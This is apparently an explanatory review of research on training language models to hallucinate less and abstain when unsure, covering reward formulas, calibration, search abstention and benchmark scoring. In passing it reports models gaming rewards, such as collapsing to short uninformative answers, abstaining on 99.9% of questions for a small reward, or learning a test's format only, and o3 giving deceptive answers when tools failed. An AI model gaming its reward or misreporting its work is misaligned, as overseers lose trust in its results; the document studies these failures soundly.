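In this experiment, rewarding precision alone produced answers with more supported claims than the original model's, contrary to the usual worry that it makes answers less detailed. GPT-4o rated them lower, however, because some of the facts were irrelevant. The formula may have discouraged very short answers, since dividing by T + 1 gives a single true claim a score of only 0.5. The imitation stage did reduce detail, from 23.5 supported claims per answer to 17.5.

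For their main model, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues chose the version with terms for precision and relevance but none for detail. It lowered the share of unsupported claims from 55.0% to 31.9%. They used VeriScore for both training and testing, though with a different language model inside it each time. No people checked the results, so some of the improvement could come from claims that suit VeriScore. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also adds a reward for general quality and a penalty for excessive length.

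#### One contradiction loses the reward

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) tested a cruder reward. A checking model compares the whole answer with passages from web pages collected in advance. The answer gets a reward of 1 if the checker finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. "I don't know" also gets 1, because it contradicts nothing.

This reward creates strong pressure towards short answers, because a longer answer is more likely to contain at least one error. To counter this pressure, the training also penalises changes to the model:

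training goal = reward − β × difference from the original model

The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's word probabilities have moved. In one test with β at 0.001, the model learned to write very short, uninformative answers. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this.

Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, improved on both long and short answers. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6 while correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so the claims it left out were mostly errors.

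On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the model gave about 20 right answers and 71 wrong ones per 100 questions before training, and abstained on 8. After training, it gave 18 right answers and 27 wrong ones, and abstained on 55. The paper's summary describes this as 44.4% fewer incorrect answers, but 44.4 is the drop in percentage points. The number of wrong answers fell by 62%. The trained model was still wrong on 60% of the questions it attempted.

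Chen, Asai and colleagues also checked how often the trained model abstained on questions it could have answered, by telling it to guess every time. It then got 20.6% of the PopQA questions right, compared with 18.0% when it could abstain, so it had given up only about 3 right answers in every 55 abstentions. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test of advanced science, it gave up about 5 in every 27. Random guessing among the four options would have done slightly better, so the model lost little by abstaining on these questions.

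Scores on mathematics and programming changed by less than 3 points in either direction. However, the researchers stopped training if the score on any test of general ability dropped by more than 10%, which limited how much damage could appear in the results.

The share of incorrect claims in long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4% when the model was trained with a general reward for quality, in which a language model rated each answer from 0 to 10. In one example, correcting a factual error raised an answer's rating by only 0.1. Rewards of this kind are common in training chatbots, so they may be another source of hallucination.

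The checker flags only contradictions, so it does not penalize an invented detail that no page mentions. The reward is likely to work worst on obscure subjects, where models make the most errors. Li and Ng's FSPO avoids part of this problem by rewarding only sentences that the sources support.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model can also answer every question and state how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, developed a method for this called Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. With c as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

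reward = c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters use to judge predictions such as a 70% chance of rain.

| Stated confidence (%) | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1.00 | −0.90 |
| 60 | 0.84 | −0.36 |
| 20 | 0.36 | −0.04 |

A wrong answer stated with 95% confidence gets a reward of about −0.90, while one stated with 20% confidence gets −0.04. If the model's best answer has a 20% chance of being right, stating 20% gives an average reward of 0.04, and stating 95% gives −0.52. In general, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance p, and it is then p². Because p² rises with p, the reward also favors choosing the answer most likely to be right.

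Some other scoring rules lack this second property, including the common logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes without limit. If it replaced the Brier score, an honest answer with a 20% chance of being right would earn −0.30 on average. An absurd answer with a stated confidence of 0 would earn 0, so the model would do better by being wrong on purpose.

The Brier version has a related weakness on very hard questions. At a 1% chance of success, the average reward is 0.0001, so training barely favors the model's best guess over nonsense. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026), a theoretical paper, concludes that correctness should carry more weight than the confidence score, whereas RLCR weights them equally.

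Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples, so the model often had incomplete evidence, as it would after a poor search. The table compares RLCR with an ordinary outcome reward. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

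| Questions | Accuracy, outcome reward (%) | Accuracy, RLCR (%) | Calibration error, outcome reward | Calibration error, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.0 | 62.1 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Six other datasets | 53.9 | 56.2 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, after training on mathematics | 72.9 | 72.7 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

RLCR did not reduce the number of wrong answers on HotpotQA, but it made them easier to recognise. With the ordinary reward, right answers were no more likely than wrong ones to come with high confidence. After RLCR, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 69% of the time. A user or a program could discard answers below a minimum confidence, but the scores overlap enough that this would also discard many right answers.

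The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects. On the six other datasets, stated confidence still differed from accuracy by about 21 points, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question. Answers also became longer, going from 92 to 249 tokens (words or parts of words) on HotpotQA, because the model wrote an analysis of its own uncertainty. Without this analysis, it used 113 tokens and had a calibration error of 0.09, so most of the benefit came from the reward.

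One version had a more serious drawback. Before training on mathematics, the researchers had the model imitate 500 analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1. Its calibration improved further, but its accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, compared with 52.5% after ordinary outcome training. They suspect that the imitation stage made it forget some of what it had learned.

### Abstaining when a search fails

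Developers usually train search models with the same outcome reward as other reasoning models, so guessing still gives the highest expected reward when the retrieved pages do not contain the answer.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, changed this reward for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a tool that searches Wikipedia. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the reward for abstaining depends on the question. They first measured p, the share of attempts at each question that an earlier version of the model got right, and started from

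reward for abstaining = 1 − pᵞ

During training, they lower this reward if the model abstains more often than expected and raise it if it abstains less often. The exponent γ, which they call the "courage" factor, controls how readily the model answers. At their preferred value of 0.2, the reward for abstaining starts at 0.45 points on a question that the earlier model got right 5% of the time, 0.21 points at 30% and 0.02 points at 90%. Since wrong answers aren't penalized, guessing earns more on average than abstaining whenever the chance of being right is higher than the reward for abstaining.

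The table gives averages over three sets of questions that require several facts, with the wrong answers calculated from the other columns.

| Reward for abstaining | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2 | 43.6 | 1.2 |
| Always 0.2 | 48.8 | 27.3 | 23.9 |
| Always 0.4 | 46.9 | 19.3 | 33.8 |
| Adjusted to the question | 52.9 | 27.9 | 19.2 |

The adjusted reward reduced wrong answers by about 16 per 100 questions and right answers by about 2. A fixed reward of 0.2 led to almost the same number of wrong answers but reduced right answers by 6. Someone who cares mainly about avoiding errors might prefer a fixed reward of 0.4, which left 19 wrong answers.

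All these models were first trained to imitate 5,000 examples of successful searching by a stronger model. Without this training, a fixed reward of only 0.05 for abstaining made the model abstain on 99.9% of questions. Searching well takes many steps, and an untrained model rarely succeeds, while abstaining earns a small reward every time. *KARL* describes the same problem.

Zhang and colleagues also tried mixing unanswerable questions into the training, as Shi and colleagues had done for mathematics. With 30% unanswerable questions, the model without preparation abstained on 52% of the test questions, and its accuracy fell from 47% to 31%. The unanswerable questions had almost no effect on the prepared model, which abstained on fewer than 2%. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) uses a similar reward for questions about time, giving a full point for "No Answer" if the question has no answer and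 nothing if it has one. This reward still favors guessing over abstaining on an answerable question, however unlikely the guess is to be right.

Few of these experiments deal with citations. Zhang and colleagues had a language model judge the quality of citations during training, but their main results cover only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, so they don't show whether the citations improved. A reward for citation precision alone would probably have the same weakness as a reward for factual precision, because a model could earn it by giving one citation that clearly supports its claim and leaving its other claims without sources.

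### What the methods cost

The next table compares the methods on errors, right answers and other skills. For TruthRL, RLCR and the search method, the baseline is the same model trained with an ordinary outcome reward. For the two methods that check web pages, it is the original model.

| Reward | Errors (%) | Right answers (%) | Mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-way (TruthRL), with documents | 39.5 → 19.4 | 60.3 → 56.6 | school mathematics slightly better than the original model, no results for code |
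| Precision and relevance | 55.0 → 31.9 of claims | 23.5 → 29.0 supported claims per answer | no results |
| No contradictions, PopQA | 71.2 → 26.8 | 20 → 18 | changes of less than 3 points |
| Confidence (RLCR), HotpotQA | 37.0 → 37.9 | 63.0 → 62.1 | mathematics 72.9 → 72.7, no results for code |
| Abstention in search | 43.6 → 27.9 | 55.2 → 52.9 | no results |

The tests differ too much to rank the methods, but the methods removed many more errors than correct answers. The drop in correct answers is only a rough measure of excessive abstention, because training can improve a model's answers to some questions while making it abstain on others.

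The effect on mathematics was milder than in Shi and colleagues' experiments, where all four models became less accurate on competition problems. Those experiments rewarded "I don't know" on mathematical problems, while TruthRL and the no-contradiction reward were applied to factual questions, so the choice of training questions may matter as much as the reward. There are few results for programming, and those in the table come from a single model with 8 billion parameters.

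All the figures in this table come from open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A larger model has learned more facts and has fewer errors to remove, and TruthRL's reductions were smaller for the 32- and 70-billion-parameter models. None of these experiments used a model as large as o3's likely competitors, such as DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

### What OpenAI discloses about GPT-5

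Researchers at Meta, ByteDance and Alibaba wrote or co-wrote several of these papers, but this is not evidence that the companies train their products the same way. Developers describe the training of their main models only in outline.

According to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI trained GPT-5 both to browse effectively and to make fewer factual errors when answering from memory, because ChatGPT can browse by default but many developers use the models without a browsing tool. The card does not describe the rewards used in training, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI penalised wrong answers, checked claims against web pages or did something else.

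OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking to admit failure by giving it tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarding it for reporting that it could not complete them. Some were programming tasks that were too large or needed hardware the model could not access. Others required a search tool that OpenAI had disabled, or asked about a missing image.

The model improved most in tests that closely resembled this training. It gave deceptive answers far less often than o3 when browsing tools failed or images were missing, and did better than o3 on 10 of 11 kinds of obstacle in programming tasks. Its lead over o3 was much smaller on AbstentionBench, which covers many other reasons to abstain. The tests measure different things, but the result suggests that learning to report a broken tool does not fully teach a model to recognise an unanswerable question.

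SimpleQA tests whether a model admits ignorance of obscure facts, which is also different from admitting that a task is impossible. On that test, gpt-5-thinking-nano was right on only about a quarter of the questions it chose to answer, while a model that perfectly followed TruthRL's 50% threshold would have been right on at least half. Either OpenAI's training rewards guessing at lower odds, or the model overestimates its chances of being right.

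## Tests that give credit for admitting ignorance

Training a model to abstain usually makes it give fewer right answers, so a developer whose models compete on accuracy has little reason to do it. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose changing the tests. Each question would come with a confidence target t and a scoring rule under which guessing would lower a model's expected score whenever its confidence was below t.

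### Stating the target in the question

The added instruction would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses

penalty = t ÷ (1 − t)

At t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. At 80% confidence, answering gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average. At 70% confidence, answering loses 0.2 points on average, so the model should abstain. The preprint gives a penalty of 2 for this target, which is evidently a mistake, because 2 points would put the threshold at 67%. A target of 0 gives ordinary scoring.

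The version in *Nature* presents the same rule as credit for abstaining. At t = 0.75, a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0.75 and a wrong answer 0. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3 again, so the best strategy doesn't change.

Exams for people, such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have long used such penalties and explained the rule in their instructions. Kalai and colleagues think stating the rule matters for models too. If a test doesn't say how many points it deducts, developers have to guess how cautious a model the testers want, and no single model will suit every test. With the target stated in the question, one model could in principle do best at every target by adjusting how readily it answers. Testers can check whether a model does this by asking the same questions at several targets and comparing the error rates.

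When targets are high, a single error can outweigh many other answers in testing, as it did in the training by He and colleagues. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a similar remedy, giving 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one, so no answer can lose more than a point.

### Why a new hallucination test is not enough

Suppose two models know the answers to the same 60 of 100 questions. On the other 40, one abstains and the other guesses, getting 4 right. The guesser has the higher accuracy, 64% to 60%, but if each wrong answer loses 3 points and each right answer earns 1, it scores −44 and the model that abstained scores 60.

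Most well-known benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten, including tests of science, mathematics and programming, and this was true of nine. The exception, WildBench, has a language model rate answers from 1 to 10, but under its instructions an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination. If a developer adds one hallucination test to such a list, the other nine still reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues therefore want confidence targets in the benchmarks that developers already use, such as SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair real software.

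Artificial Analysis runs a version of a legal benchmark by Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. Since its latest revision, work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion. This gives models a reason to leave out doubtful details. But a model still earns nothing for reporting that it can't do a task, so attempting the task is still the better strategy even when the chance of success is small.

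### What models do when told the penalty

Telling models that wrong answers will be penalized may not make them abstain. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 leading models that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer and that they could abstain. The questions came from tests of school mathematics, medicine and advanced science. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong. At the highest penalty, a model that answers 90% of questions correctly and 10% incorrectly loses about 9 points per question on average, while a model that always abstains scores zero.

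A model that is usually right can sensibly answer nearly everything at a penalty of 1, so only the higher penalties show a failure. The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested on SimpleQA did abstain more as the target rose, but not nearly enough. Obscure facts may prompt more doubt than mathematics problems.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that a prompt's wording can affect abstention far more than the target does. He tested 12 versions of four small open models on short factual questions, using the rule from the *Nature* paper. At a target of t = 0.75, they abstained on 20% of the questions. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. Raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point with that line and slightly reduced it without the line. The 91% alone would have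 wrongly suggested that the models were following the rule.

Larger models can be sensitive to wording too. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 27B with an instruction to abstain when its confidence fell below a stated threshold. Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The study then tested 20 paraphrases of the instruction, and with 13 of them Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%.

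Moon's results support the objection that developers could train models on the wording of a test and leave their general behaviour unchanged. Moon trained a model with 7 billion parameters on targets of 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a target it had not seen, when it should have answered more at the lower target. Training on four targets corrected this order. But when Moon placed "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, the model went back to answering about 93% of the time.

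He and colleagues had more success with their training method. On competition mathematics, their model responded to differences of only one percentage point between targets, and its accuracy generally met the target even at 95%, which was higher than any target used in training. Mohamadi and colleagues found that a single model trained on several penalties responded only weakly to them, so the training method probably matters. Moon's results are a reason to test any such model with several wordings as well as several targets.

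### Whether models can judge their own chances

To follow the rule, a model needs a reasonable estimate of its chance of being right, and the quality of that estimate can depend heavily on the subject. On school mathematics, the 30-billion-parameter model from He and colleagues met every accuracy target from 0% to 90%. On SimpleQA Verified, its accuracy on the questions it attempted was on average 37 percentage points below the target.

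When told to answer everything, this model got 8.3% of the SimpleQA Verified questions right. If the accuracy of its attempts had stayed at 8.3% at every target, the average shortfall would have been 37.5 points, almost exactly what He and colleagues measured. The model abstained more often than one trained with an ordinary outcome reward, but the answers it still gave were hardly more reliable. He and colleagues suggest that errors on such tests mostly come from missing knowledge, so the model has little basis for telling the questions it can answer from those it can't.

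Other evidence suggests that models have usable information about their own reliability but fail to act on it. Moon separately asked each model whether its answer was correct, used questions with known answers to convert the reply into a probability, and had software discard answers whose probability was below a target. At a target of 0.5, the system kept 46% of the answers, and 71% of those were right. At 0.75 it kept 17%, of which 82% were right, and at 0.9 it kept 4%, of which 89% were right. The conversion did not always transfer to other datasets. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it to the more obscure PopQA, the system scored worse at 0.75 than it would have by never answering.

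Even when Moon told the models the probability that an answer was right, the stated target had almost no effect on whether they gave it, so poor self-knowledge is not the only obstacle.

### What abstention costs users

Suppose a model is 70% sure of its answer to each of ten questions. With a confidence target of 0.75, it abstains on all ten, which prevents about three wrong answers but also withholds about seven right ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

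Mohamadi and colleagues measured this drawback by training copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on hard math problems, using different penalties. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the other columns.

| Penalty in training | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 89 | 11.4 | near 0 |
| 1 | 87.6 | 6.25 | about 6 |
| 10 | about 63 | 2.75 | 34.4 |

The first step removed almost half the errors and lost about one right answer per 100 questions. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 removed another 3.5 wrong answers per 100 but also lost about 25 right ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least about seven times as much harm as a right answer does good.

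Mohamadi and colleagues reply that when one model abstains, the question can go to another. In their system, the model that abstains most gets each question first, and the questions it declines pass to models that abstain less. This system answered 90% of the mathematics problems correctly, with an average of 1.58 attempts per problem. But the last model answers almost everything, so nearly all of the other 10% must be wrong answers. The system therefore recovers the withheld answers but also brings back most of the errors that abstaining had avoided. Handing the question to a person or a search engine should work better, because either can add information.

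A model can also give a vaguer answer. When asked for Kalai's birthday, it could say "sometime in autumn", which is true and more useful than "I don't know", but a test with only three grades has no suitable grade for that answer. Kalai and colleagues accept this limitation and argue that three grades are still better than two. These experiments scored answers against references and did not ask users, so they don't show how much abstention people will tolerate in practice. Mohamadi and colleagues note that training on people's preferences can treat abstention as unhelpful, which suggests that some users would dislike it.

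### AA-Omniscience since November 2025

The AA-Omniscience benchmark implements part of the proposal. Its main score deducts one point for a wrong answer, which amounts to a confidence target of 0.5, but its instructions to the models do not give a number. It is also a separate hallucination test, the kind that Kalai and colleagues consider insufficient on its own.

The lowest hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis (2025) highlighted at the launch was 28%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku, although the accompanying paper gives 26%. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that only four of 40 models had an overall score above zero, with Gemini 3 Pro in the lead at 13. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy and a hallucination rate of 86%, compared with 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. As of November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest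 hallucination rate on the leaderboard, at 4%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest overall score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%.

A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. MiniCPM5-1B had a rate of 1% in September 2026, though it has only about a billion parameters and can store few specialist facts. Argon, whose rate is 4%, must have abstained or given a partial answer on about half of the questions or more. Its score is not among the top three, so it can be no higher than the 46 of Claude Fable 5.1, which is third. With a rate of 4%, that limits its accuracy to about 48%.

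The published figures are enough to calculate the shares of right and wrong answers and rescore the models at other targets. The table shows points per 100 questions, calculated from rounded shares.

| Model | Version of the test | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | t = 0 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57 | 37 | 57 | 20 | −54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | 46 | 20 | 46 | 26 | −14 |
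| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68 | 22 | 68 | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59 | 5 | 59 | 54 | 44 |

Within each version, the models' ranking reverses between t = 0 and t = 0.5. Fable 5.1 and Carbon score the same when the penalty for an error is about half a point, which corresponds to a target of roughly t = 0.35. Fable 5.1 is the better choice for someone who would penalize errors less than that, even though its hallucination rate works out to about 69%. However, the models did not know these targets when they answered and might have behaved differently if they had.

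### Whether the test or the training changed

Version 1.1, released in October 2026, removed easy questions, so scores from the two versions are hard to compare. This change can't explain the low hallucination rates, though, because the rate leaves out right answers. Removing questions that a model had answered correctly doesn't affect it.

On the old version of the test, Artificial Analysis measured almost the same accuracy for Gemini 3 Pro (56%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (55%). DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports a hallucination rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 50%. The newer model therefore gave about 16 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions. Since accuracy barely changed, Google must have changed how readily the model answers, most likely through training. Not every model has changed this way, as Fable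 5.1's high hallucination rate shows.

It is harder to tell whether such training made the models more careful in general or only on questions like these. Artificial Analysis keeps some of its questions private, and 86 models scored almost the same on these as on the public ones, with an average difference of 0.2 points, so memorised answers are not a significant factor. But the private questions have the same format, so a model that had learned to abstain in response to that format would do equally well on them. Rewording the instructions, as Moon did, would test for this, as would asking the same models obscure questions in ordinary conversation without mentioning confidence. The strongest evidence would be a developer's published results from before and after its abstention training, on several tests it had not used in development.

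AA-Omniscience also measures only what models recall without search. A model with access to search can look up an answer if it recognises that it doesn't know it, but may never search if it guesses instead. The benchmark's hallucination rate could therefore matter for search products too, but it does not measure how often models choose to search or whether they read the pages they find correctly.
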